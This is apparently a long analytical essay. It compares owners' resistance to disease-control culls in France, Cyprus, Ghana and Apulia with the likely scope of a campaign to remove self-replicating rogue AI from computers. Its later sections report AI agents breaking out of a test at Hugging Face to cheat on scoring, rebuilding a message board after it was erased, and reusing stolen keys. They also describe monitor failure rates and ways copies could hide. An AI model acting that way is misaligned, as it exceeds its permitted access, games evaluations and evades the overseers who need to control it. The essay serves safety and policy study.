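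The last recorded outbreak was on 2 January 2026. Cold weather suppresses the flies, so a quiet winter was weak evidence that the disease was gone. But Personeni (2026), in *La D.N.C., un an après*, reported in October that France had found no outbreak since January, so the disease had not returned during a full fly season. France has kept some precautions. In the Doubs, 42 percent of the farms concerned had revaccinated by 2 December, according to macommune.info's *Retrouvez toutes les infos dermatose nodulaire*. A drill in the Loire valley in late November still included killing a herd on the farm, according to Sweet FM's *Dermatose nodulaire* (2026), although the farmer who hosted it asked officials to consider sparing cattle he kept on separate sites.

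France killed herds and vaccinated 1.7 million cattle in the same places, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the success.

### Foot-and-mouth disease in Cyprus

Foot-and-mouth disease appeared in December 2025 in the north of Cyprus, which the Republic's government does not control and where EU law does not apply in practice. On 20 February 2026 the Republic confirmed it on three farms near Larnaca. Farmers protested against the killing of whole herds. On 10 March officials told members of parliament that they had asked the EU for an exemption and would kill only animals with severe symptoms while they waited for an answer, according to Cyprus Mail's *FMD treatment in Cyprus cannot differ from that in the EU* (2026).

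Within three days, Olivér Várhelyi, the EU commissioner for animal welfare, flew to Cyprus and told farmers and the president that the rules allowed no exception, according to Politis' *EU Commissioner Rules Out Relaxation of Foot-And-Mouth Measures in Cyprus*. News reports the next day described demonstrators in the village of Oroklini blocking a road to keep vets away from condemned animals. The European Commission then put the whole Republic under movement and export restrictions. Vets had killed only about half the animals on infected farms by then, and the Commission considered this the main reason the virus was still active, Sigmalive's *EU imposes island-wide foot-and-mouth restrictions on Cyprus* (2026) reported.

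The Commission's explanation is plausible. A timeline from Northern Ireland's agriculture department lists 40 outbreaks in the Republic on 17 March and 85 on 17 April, so the total doubled in about four weeks. If the epidemic was growing at that pace, starting full control two weeks late would have produced roughly 40 percent more infected farms. But some of the farms counted in April had caught the virus before the protests, and vaccination had only just begun. Várhelyi pointed to Hungary and Slovakia, which had eliminated the disease in 2025 after five and six outbreaks, but neither country had a neighbour that was leaving infected herds alive.

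The Cypriot farmers' best argument was that the virus might return from the north however many herds the Republic destroyed, because authorities there vaccinated but killed few animals. When vets found the disease at Pachna, about 70 kilometres from the nearest earlier outbreak, members of a group called Voice of Farmers gathered there to stop the cull. Their president, Neophytos Neophytou, made this argument and demanded new tests, according to Politis' *Livestock Farmers Gather in Pachna to Prevent Animal Cull*. Nikolaou (2026), in *FOOT AND MOUTH*, describes a crowd at Pachna taking blood samples and the keys to an official vehicle away from state vets. The cabinet responded by proposing to raise the maximum prison sentence for breaking animal health law from six months to five years.

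Farmers got little help from the courts. A farmer at Dromolaxia applied on 2 June to suspend the killing of his animals. The court heard him on 4 June and rejected the application the next day, finding that money could later compensate him for his loss (Politis, *Court Clears Slaughter of Animals at Dromolaxia Farm After Foot-and-Mouth Case*, 2026).

The veterinary services made one notable concession, sparing a flock of Cypriot fat-tailed sheep, a rare local breed, on strict conditions. They used an exception in the European rules, which Politis' *Cyprus Grants Exception for Fat-Tailed Sheep Farm in Dromolaxia* identifies as Article 12. So the rules were less absolute than Várhelyi had said, but the exception depended on the breed's scientific value, not on the number of protesters.

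New outbreaks slowed to 13 between late May and mid-July. In October officials ordered about 2,000 more animals killed on five farms that sampling had identified since July. A senior agriculture official insisted that these were old infections, not a resurgence, according to Sigmalive's *Δεν υπάρχει αναζωπύρωση του αφθώδους πυρετού* (2026). Politis' *Αφθώδης πυρετός* (2026) reported a total of 126 infected farms and more than 80,000 animals killed by 3 November. Farmers were still waiting for compensation and permission to restock. A week later the first replacement animals for an affected farm, 28 sheep and goats, arrived in the Pachna area, according to Cyprus Mail's *First replacement animals arrive at FMD affected farm* (2026). The epidemic looks close to its end, but Cyprus has not yet regained disease-free status.

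### Cocoa trees in the Gold Coast

The Gold Coast was a British colony and the world's largest cocoa producer when scientists identified swollen shoot there in 1936. Mealybugs spread the virus between trees, and most infected trees die within a few years. No treatment exists, so the government chose to cut infected trees down and made cutting compulsory from the end of 1946.

Crews mainly removed trees with symptoms, so this was not strictly a cull of healthy hosts. The difference mattered little to farmers, because many condemned trees still bore pods, cocoa prices were high after the war, and replacements would take years to bear.

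In February 1948 police in Accra fired on a march of former soldiers, and riots spread to other towns. The Watson commission, which London sent to investigate, listed the cutting of cocoa trees among the grievances behind the unrest. The government suspended compulsory cutting and invited foreign scientists to review the policy. The scientists found no other way to control the disease, and cutting resumed with better compensation. Opposition to compulsion also helped Kwame Nkrumah's party in the countryside. After the party won the 1951 election, his government relied on persuasion for a time, then returned to compulsion.

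Ghana has since removed some 200 million trees, and it still has swollen shoot. The protests changed the policy by stopping the cutting and raising the payments, but it is much harder to blame them for the survival of the virus. Compulsory cutting began ten years after the virus was discovered, when millions of trees were already infected. Several native forest trees also carry the virus, and an infected cocoa tree can look healthy for months. Crews would have faced the same difficulties even with every farmer's full consent. The elected government followed the same scientific advice as the colonial government before it, which suggests that Nkrumah had objected to how the British applied that advice.

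### Olive trees in Apulia

In October 2013 Italian scientists identified the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* in dying olive trees near Gallipoli, in the heel of Italy. Spittlebugs, small insects that feed on sap, spread it. An infected tree may show no symptoms for a year or more, and the disease already covered thousands of hectares when scientists discovered it.

European rules of May 2015 required Italy to remove every host plant within 100 metres of one infected with the bacterium Xylella fastidiosa, healthy or not, in places where it was still trying to eradicate the disease. A circle of that radius covers 3.1 hectares and would contain about 310 olive trees, some of them centuries old, at 100 trees per hectare, a reasonable figure for an old grove. Owners and environmental groups blocked crews, climbed trees and went to court. Many doubted that the bacterium was killing the trees.

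In December 2015 prosecutors in Lecce went further than any Florida court had. They seized the condemned trees as evidence and put the official in charge of the campaign and several scientists under investigation on suspicion of helping the disease to spread. Cutting stopped for about seven months. The European Court of Justice upheld the 100-metre rule in June 2016, and in 2019 an Italian judge closed the investigation without charges. That year the European court ruled that Italy had failed to remove infected trees promptly enough. Meanwhile the bacterium spread north. Growers' organisations put the number of infected trees at about 21 million.

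Apulia is probably the best evidence that resistance leads to endemic management, because the halt came while officials were trying to contain the disease. But the EU had already given up on eradication in the province of Lecce in the same May 2015 rules, seven months before the prosecutors acted. The resistance may therefore have led to the loss of olive groves farther north, but it did not prevent eradication in Lecce. In 2020 the EU halved the radius for clearing healthy hosts to 50 metres, which reduced the area to a quarter, and opponents could count this as a partial success.

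### The campaigns compared

The table puts these four beside the earlier campaigns. "Delay" means time during which opponents kept crews from hosts they would otherwise have destroyed.

| Campaign | Owners | Resistance | Delay | Change of policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Coast cocoa, from 1946 | Small farmers | Protests, refusals, part in wider riots | Months, more than once | Pauses, better payment | Endemic |
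| Florida citrus canker, 1995–2006 | Homeowners and growers | Lawsuits, later growers' lobbying | Up to 48–58 months in all | Eradication abandoned | Endemic |
| Hong Kong poultry, 1997 | Farms and traders | Little | None of note | None | Outbreak ended, virus returned in 2001 |
| Britain, foot-and-mouth, 2001 | Livestock farmers | Refusals, appeals, publicity | Days or weeks, farm by farm | Vets could spare neighbouring cattle | Eradicated |
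| Emerald citrus canker, 2004–2009 | Mostly commercial growers | Growers wanted a larger cull | None from refusals | Wider cull | Eradicated |
| Egypt, Indonesia and Vietnam, poultry, from 2003 | Millions of households | Concealment | Unknown | Vaccination, less mass culling | Endemic |
| Apulia olives, from 2013 | Olive growers | Blockades, lawsuits, criminal inquiry | About seven months | Smaller radius | Endemic in the south |
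| South Korea poultry, 2020–2021 | Commercial farms | Refusal, protests | Two months at one farm | Radius cut from 3 km to 1 km | Outbreaks cleared, virus returns |
| Edgewood ostriches, 2024–2025 | One farm | Non-reporting, lawsuits, protests | Ten months | None | Flock killed |
| France, lumpy skin disease, 2025–2026 | Cattle farmers | Blockades, illegal movements | Days | Wider vaccination, aid fund | No outbreak from January to October 2026 |
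| Cyprus, foot-and-mouth, 2026 | Livestock farmers | Blockades, violence, a lawsuit | Weeks | Brief selective culling, rare breed spared | Declining, not yet declared free |

In four of the eleven rows, the disease ended up endemic. Resistance also changed something in most of the others, but usually only peripheral parts of the campaign. Britain and South Korea gave up some killing on farms where nobody had found infection. France and Cyprus, where the argument was about healthy-looking animals in herds with confirmed cases, went on killing whole herds almost without exception. Governments seem more willing to spare a neighbour's animals than the rest of an infected herd, where the evidence of infection is much stronger.

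### What seems to decide the outcome

A government that has a vaccine can offer protesters a compromise instead of giving in. France could vaccinate more cattle while it went on killing infected herds. Florida had only sprays, which could limit canker but not eliminate it. But a vaccine also has to reach most hosts, and foreign buyers have to accept products from vaccinated animals. Britain left its foot-and-mouth vaccine unused in 2001, and Egypt vaccinated its poultry but still has bird flu.

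An outside enforcer can make a national government keep destroying hosts when it would prefer to give in to resistance. Cyprus is the clearest example, because its officials had already begun to spare animals without severe symptoms when the Commission refused the exemption. Italy was under the same Commission but behaved differently, most likely because it would feel the penalty much later. Cyprus faced export restrictions within days, and the head of its veterinary association warned of an embargo that could reach halloumi, the country's best-known cheese (Karagiorgas, *EU rules fuel Cyprus culling clash as farmers threaten protests*). Halloumi producers therefore had a reason to want the culls finished. Italy faced a court case that took almost four years, which is too slow to put much pressure on a government during an epidemic. Apulian olive oil remained on sale throughout, since the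 bacterium does not affect it.

Where a disease survives somewhere the campaign cannot reach, owners can reasonably ask what their losses will achieve. Cypriot farmers asked this about the north of the island, and poultry farmers ask it about wild birds. Governments have seldom stopped for this reason. Canada killed the Edgewood ostriches knowing that wild ducks would bring the virus back. Such a reservoir affects the outcome more than the policy. It can make a disease permanent even if every owner cooperates, which makes refusals look more powerful than they are.

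Owners' political influence matters most when they agree with one another. French farmers are known for effective road blockades, but their largest union supported the culls, as the National Farmers' Union had in Britain. Florida's campaign continued despite opposition from homeowners but ended when growers opposed it. In the Gold Coast, the farmers' grievance became part of a movement for self-government, so the colonial authorities risked losing political control as well as cocoa. Even there, the farmers won pauses and money, but the cutting continued.

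Speed has the most consistent record of the five factors. Hong Kong killed its poultry within days. Cyprus resolved a lawsuit in three days, and Italy's highest administrative court settled a dispute over lumpy skin disease culls in Sardinia on 29 August 2025, about two months after the disease reached the country. In Florida and Apulia, by contrast, judges and prosecutors protected hosts for months at a time while the disease spread. The harm from a delay depends on its length relative to the disease's doubling time. A ten-month delay at Edgewood did little visible harm because it affected one isolated flock. In the Jura herd, a delay of eight days was long enough for most of the cattle to develop lesions.

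But speed may partly depend on the kind of disease. Canker, swollen shoot and *Xylella* all have long latent periods, and all had spread widely before serious campaigns began. Foot-and-mouth disease makes cattle visibly ill within days, so vets usually find it earlier. Three of the four campaigns against tree diseases in the table failed, and they might have failed even if owners had resisted less. The exception was at Emerald, where the infected area was small and growers offered up their own trees, so we can't tell from that case which of the two mattered more.

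### Why the sample is misleading

These eleven rows are not a random sample of eradication campaigns. Most are here because people fought the campaigns in public, which left court rulings, inquiries and newspaper stories. It is easy to overlook quick campaigns like Germany's in 2025, which eliminated foot-and-mouth disease after a single outbreak in a herd of water buffalo. Germany regained its disease-free status in about three months.

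This selection can make resistance appear to cause failure even when it has no effect. Suppose that one in five campaigns fails whether or not owners resist. Of 50 campaigns that meet fierce resistance, ten fail and 40 succeed. If historians write about all ten failures but only ten of the successes, half of the resisted campaigns that readers learn about will have failed, although the true rate is one in five.

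Resistance can also be the result of a campaign going badly rather than the cause, because such a campaign lasts longer and destroys more hosts. Britain's cull ended before most lawsuits could get far, while Florida's campaign lasted long enough to lose many of its supporters.

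## What a campaign against rogue AI would have to shut down

No government has had to clear a rogue AI population from other people's computers, so researchers can only estimate what a campaign would involve. Their proposals range from disconnecting a single server to detonating nuclear warheads in space. The narrower measures would affect people whose computers might hold a copy of the AI, while the broadest would also harm people who own no computer.

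### Computers as hosts

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A working copy also needs application code and supporting software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as setting up a complete, functioning copy, with all three components, on other machines without human supervision.

A host needs enough memory and processing power to run the model. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. That is about 31 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop, though a few specialised AI servers could hold it. Smaller models fit on a good home computer. A cheap external drive could store the larger model without being able to run it, so a campaign would have to find inactive copies as well as active ones. Some hosts with inactive copies would show no sign of infection,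 as happens with some infected citrus trees.

Rented cloud servers would probably be the easiest hosts to clear, because the provider knows which customer is using each one and can cut that customer off. If a rogue AI were using a stolen account, cutting it off would also lock out the account's owner. A data centre belongs to one company, but shutting it down could cut off thousands of customers. Privately owned machines in universities, small firms and homes would be the hardest to clear, because nobody has a list of them. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of computers that no one monitors. Authorities might still stop such a model spreading if only a small group had the weights, but their chances would be much lower once thousands of people had downloaded them.

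### From threat model to experiments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did much to develop the idea that such copies could form a lasting population. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes set it out in METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. *The Closing Window* summarises the danger as an AI that can obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. As in an epidemic, the population would sustain itself only if each copy, on average, started at least one other before someone removed it.

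AI systems have since come closer to doing this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that they still could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a June survey, cites one study in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine, and another in which models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs but could not manage the whole process.

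*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported in May that models could break into computers and copy themselves. It separates the threat of people deliberately releasing an AI from that of an AI acting on its own initiative, and acknowledges that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. But there would be "no single off switch" once copies had spread beyond their original computers.

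### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can run commands on a computer) broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

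According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered four accounts on four other services, using login details already exposed on the internet. OpenAI (2026) said they used one account as a relay and another for storage. The owners of those accounts were bystanders, much as Miami homeowners were in the campaign against citrus canker.

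The agents at Hugging Face were still trying to pass a test, in runs that OpenAI had started. They put a small control program on Hugging Face's machines, but the models directing it were part of OpenAI's evaluation. They were not a self-sustaining population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as agents copying themselves, securing computing power and evading shutdown, so that the population outlives its original task. Activity at Hugging Face wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July. The last recorded action came the next day, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

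Hugging Face then rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models, but the company still did not know whose AI had attacked it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything using the family of experimental models mainly responsible. Six days later it shut down another version, which had been running with little traffic and which OpenAI had missed even though it was searching its own computers for its own models.

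An earlier clean-up had failed. On 5 July OpenAI took the system hosting the message board offline, and rebuilding it erased the agents' messages. But the company had not understood how important the board was, and it resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July agents from a different model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. A campaign against rogue AI would have to remove stolen keys and anything else the AI had left behind, as well as its copies.

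Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argued in August that AI agents would likely be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company within six months (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Such a deployment would run on the developer's own computers, so a campaign would need to clear other people's machines only if the copies spread further.

### Isolating known machines

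The narrowest response is to disconnect a machine known to hold a copy of the rogue AI and cancel its passwords and access keys. The owner temporarily loses the use of the machine but keeps the hardware and the data. Isolation stops the copy from spreading over the network but doesn't remove it, and this method works only on machines that someone has identified.

Companies already have tools for stopping their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt anything from a single request to a company's entire account. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI told its responders to pause an agent that triggers a serious alarm unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

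Finding every dangerous agent is harder. Anthropic, another AI company, tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. In ten trials, the monitor missed half of them every time and caught only eight every time. The test covered a company's own systems, where it can record what its agents do. Investigators would usually know much less about a stranger's computer.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every copy of an agent when it is created and requiring registered agents to report any unregistered ones they meet. This could make it harder for a rogue copy to rent servers or buy data. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that the scheme could not prevent someone from copying an open-weight model, which anyone can download, onto hardware outside the scheme.

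### Wiping suspected machines

Technicians can remove a copy of a rogue AI by erasing the computer it runs on and reinstalling the software from a clean source. The owner gets the computer back, unlike a Florida homeowner whose grapefruit tree was cut down, but loses working time and any data without a clean backup. For a small firm, that time and data may be worth far more than the computer.

The number of clean computers wiped would depend on how reliably investigators could identify copies of the AI. Suppose they scan a million computers, of which 1,000 hold a copy. Their test detects 95 percent of the copies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean computers. They would wipe 950 infected computers and 9,990 clean ones, so about 91 percent of the owners who lost data would have had no copy on their computers.

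Fifty infected computers would remain. If that number doubled every week, it would be back to 1,000 in just over four weeks. Investigators could also wipe every machine that had exchanged data with an infected one, much as canker crews cleared a circle around an infected tree, although network connections would matter more than distance. That would catch some of the missing 50 but also wipe many more clean machines.

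Wiping should work well in a single company that knows its own network and can rebuild it. Hugging Face and OpenAI both did this in July. Investigators searching millions of private computers would need either a much better test or several rounds of searching, and the owners would have to keep cooperating.

### Closing whole data centres

If investigators could not tell which servers in a building held copies of the rogue AI, they could shut down the whole building. This would stop every copy running there, including those nobody had found. It would also interrupt service for every customer who relied on those servers, which might include a hospital or a payment company. Cutting the power doesn't erase disks, so technicians would still have to check or wipe the machines before restarting them.

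Closing one building would not stop copies of an AI running elsewhere. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not shut them down. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more selective method: advanced chips would run only with a valid operating licence. Authorities could then stop particular chips without cutting power to a building. But the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into every chip, and engineers would have to make existing versions of the mechanism more secure.

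### Three options with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could conceivably do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. It examines specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. It mentions cutting power to data centres but does not assess the costs, because it is a local measure.

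The AI tools would do the least physical damage. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of it and delete them. Both would have to enter other people's computers. Digital vermin would also slow those computers down, and their designers might not be able to remove them afterwards.

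A hunter/killer AI would need enough independence to defeat a capable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer doubts that both are possible. It might have an important advantage in computing power, because a government could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever it could find. Closing data centres would weaken that advantage. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. At Hugging Face, defenders used AI for a more modest job, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

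An internet shutdown would be meant to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers disrupting the routing of traffic, disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and disconnecting cables and exchange points. The United States has the most influence over the naming system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. Most of the big companies that route traffic are probably in other countries. Disconnecting cables and exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and would probably slow global traffic without stopping it.

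Nearly everyone would lose something in an internet shutdown, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and industry all depend on the internet. Copies of the AI would still be on their hosts afterwards, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet. Vermeer suggests using AI tools before a shutdown. A tool that spreads over the internet could not reach new machines once the connections were gone.

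The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces when it explodes in space. The pulse causes voltage surges that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

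0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

People under the pulse could lose electricity, communications and the devices they rely on, whether or not a copy of the AI had ever been near them. The effect on the AI is much less certain, and nobody can find out what it would be without setting off a pulse. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large computing facilities may offer better protection than most, so it could cripple the power grid while leaving many of the intended targets intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that where authorities know which sites to target, cutting their power would probably be better.

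None of the three offers a reliable way to eradicate a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer therefore recommends preventing such an outbreak and agreeing on local and national responses in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US security officials and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

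### Matching the response to the danger

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts possible responses into three classes by severity. It distinguishes cases where an AI deliberately resists control from accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene.

| Class | Response to deliberate resistance | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checks |
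| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome | Shutdowns across several countries, severing of cross-border infrastructure |

Most measures against a rogue AI population belong in the middle column. Isolating a server is a Class 0 response, while preventing an AI from using data centres is Class 1. Gruetzemacher puts AI countermeasures in the lowest class, although Vermeer warns that people could lose control of these countermeasures too. A tool that spreads by itself through strangers' computers seems to belong in a higher class than one that searches a single company's network.

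Class 2 goes beyond computers because Gruetzemacher thinks an advanced AI operating worldwide would depend on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Shutting down power and production could therefore stop the AI even if nobody could find its individual hosts. It could also cut off hospital equipment and food supplies for people who had never used AI. Gruetzemacher would accept losses on that scale only to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

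In every class, authorities would contain the AI and then remove the remaining threat before lifting restrictions, because any inactive copies could start spreading again once networks reopened. Even a moderate response could be expensive, since losses would continue until investigators were confident they had found the last copy.

Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare backup supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders who expect a shutdown to do manageable harm are more likely to order one in time. Those leaders might also be more likely to order one by mistake. The framework does not cover how officials would detect a rogue AI or verify the danger, and a Class 2 shutdown could kill people even if the alarm was false.

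## Would owners accept it? Lessons and limits of the comparison

Nobody has yet asked large numbers of people to hand over working computers so that investigators can remove a rogue AI. Predictions about how owners would react are therefore inferences, mostly from campaigns against plant and animal diseases. Researchers who study rogue AI have written much more about how a shutdown could fail technically or legally than about the owners of the affected machines.

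### Court orders when the target doubles quickly

A court order that protects hosts does more harm the faster the infection spreads. The table applies the growth formula from the canker campaign to three delays. A Cypriot court took three days to reject a farmer's case, Florida gave homeowners ten days to obtain a stay, and the Broward injunction lasted seven months. The 18-month doubling time is a rough figure for canker, and the other doubling times are hypothetical.

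| Doubling time | Growth in three days | Growth in ten days | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.4 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 times |
| One month | 7 percent | 1.3 times | 128 times |
| One week | 1.35 times | 2.7 times | Limited only by the supply of computers |
| One day | 8 times | 1,024 times | Limited only by the supply of computers |

If a rogue AI doubled every week, a three-day stay would set the campaign back slightly more than a seven-month stay would at canker's pace. If it doubled every day, 100 infected computers would become about 100,000 during Florida's ten-day window.

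These figures depend on the protected hosts continuing to spread the infection. An infected tree spreads it for as long as it stands, but a judge could order a computer to stay disconnected until the hearing. The owner would lose the use of it for a few days but keep the data, and any copy of the AI on it could not spread over the network. The Canadian judge did something similar when she suspended the ostrich cull but left the birds in the agency's custody. Fast copying is therefore a reason to hear appeals after disconnection and before wiping, rather than to abolish them. This would not help a hospital much, since disconnection might be the harm it wanted to prevent.

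In the United States, the delay could begin before any owner sued. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI. If a private company refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court, as Britain's agriculture ministry did when farmers locked their gates.

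Colgan and his co-authors imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model into an agent for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong. The model's developer does not control the hardware, so it cannot stop the agent. An order to cut the power might also fail, since backup supplies kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

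### Proposed emergency powers

Legislators have proposed faster powers, mainly over large companies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 in response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill would generally apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI* puts the penalty for ignoring an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. A small firm running a downloaded model would fall outside these limits.

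The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) rejected the idea of a kill switch altogether. One good reason for caution is that attackers could target the shutdown mechanism itself. A hostile government could trigger it to disrupt services, and Colgan et al. warn that a rogue AI could take over the computers that carry the shutdown order.

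UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of doing so. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. If officials believed an operator was breaking these rules, they could close its premises or turn off its systems. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

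The MPs' "kill switch" amendment requires written notice only of action that officials have already taken, although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown. Shutting down first and hearing challenges later suits a target that copies itself quickly. The weakness is that only operators and providers could apply to the court, so a clinic that kept its records on the closed servers could not.

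Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not. In September the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model there would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Cypriot farmers made much the same argument about foot-and-mouth disease in the north of their island. This is a good reason not to rely on a national switch, but a country might still need one to stop an AI that was attacking its hospitals from a local data centre.

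*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported, however, that ministers were considering emergency powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government began planning in October for incidents involving autonomous agents, which it thought could unfold "quicker and wider" than other emergencies.

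### Owners who hide their machines

Egyptian households stopped reporting sick birds when reporting meant losing the flock without payment. A family with ten years of photographs on a laptop and no backup might react the same way to an order to wipe it. A laptop is also easier to hide than a flock, because it is silent and can stay in a cupboard for years.

A forum essay, *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), predicts that holdouts would defeat even a worldwide campaign. In its scenario, every government agrees to restart every computer from an official disc that removes the AI. This would take days, some hospitals would keep running on their own power, and gamers would reinstall saved games from infected memory sticks. However carefully officials explained the plan, there would be "greedy fools" and people who thought it was a conspiracy.

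The essay gives no evidence about how many people would behave like this, but it identifies a motive that poultry owners did not have. A rogue AI could hide a copy of itself inside pirated software, which the owner would not want to delete or admit to having. It could also pay someone to store discs and run them later, with a cover story convincing enough that the person never learned what was on them.

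On the other hand, most people would want a rogue AI off their computer, and owners should be less likely to hide it if reporting it takes up an afternoon than if it means losing the machine.

A computer also infects nothing while it is switched off. When its owner turns it on again, the outcome depends on whether other people have fixed the flaws that let the AI spread. If they have, a stray copy may die out, much as scattered exemptions did little damage to Britain's foot-and-mouth campaign. But an AI that could find new flaws might spread again from that one machine.

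Delay alone could leave such copies behind. In a tabletop exercise in Washington based on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world. This took a few months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players thought it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone else. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped to fight it. The result reflects the players' assumptions about the AI's abilities, so it illustrates a risk of slow shutdowns but cannot establish how they would end.

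### Companies with the most to lose

Florida's growers supported the destruction of healthy trees until the hurricanes put their own groves at risk. Cloud companies might likewise support a campaign against rogue AI while it meant wiping customers' laptops, then resist when investigators wanted to close a data centre. This is an inference, though Colgan and his co-authors also expect that commercial or legal worries could make a developer unwilling to shut down its own system.

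The proposed American fine might not overcome that reluctance. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would ruin it. But a company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, and if the order meant closing its whole business, paying the fine would be much cheaper than obeying, at least until customers left or sued.

The citrus growers at Emerald wanted a larger cull than the government did, which is a reason to expect less resistance from owners. A cloud company that was losing customers over a suspected infection might likewise want a more thorough clean-up. Governments would also find one company easier to deal with than a million households, since a single agreement could cover hundreds of thousands of servers. They could try to get that agreement before an outbreak, when no company yet knows whether its own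 buildings would have to close.

### What payment can and cannot do

Low compensation gave Florida's homeowners a reason to sue, and a small firm that lost a week's business to a clean-up would probably react badly to a $100 voucher too.

But generous payment did not end resistance in Britain, where owners of prime cattle were among the fiercest opponents of the cull. Data can be as hard to replace as a good herd. Someone who might lose an unfinished book or the only records of a business may care more about a promise to recover the files than about compensation.

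Payment could also make owners less careful, since a computer's owner, unlike a Miami homeowner, can take precautions such as installing security updates. If the government replaced every infected laptop with a new one, some people with old laptops might hope for an infection. Paying the value of the old machine, plus a fixed sum for lost time, would reduce that incentive.

### How computers differ from trees and chickens

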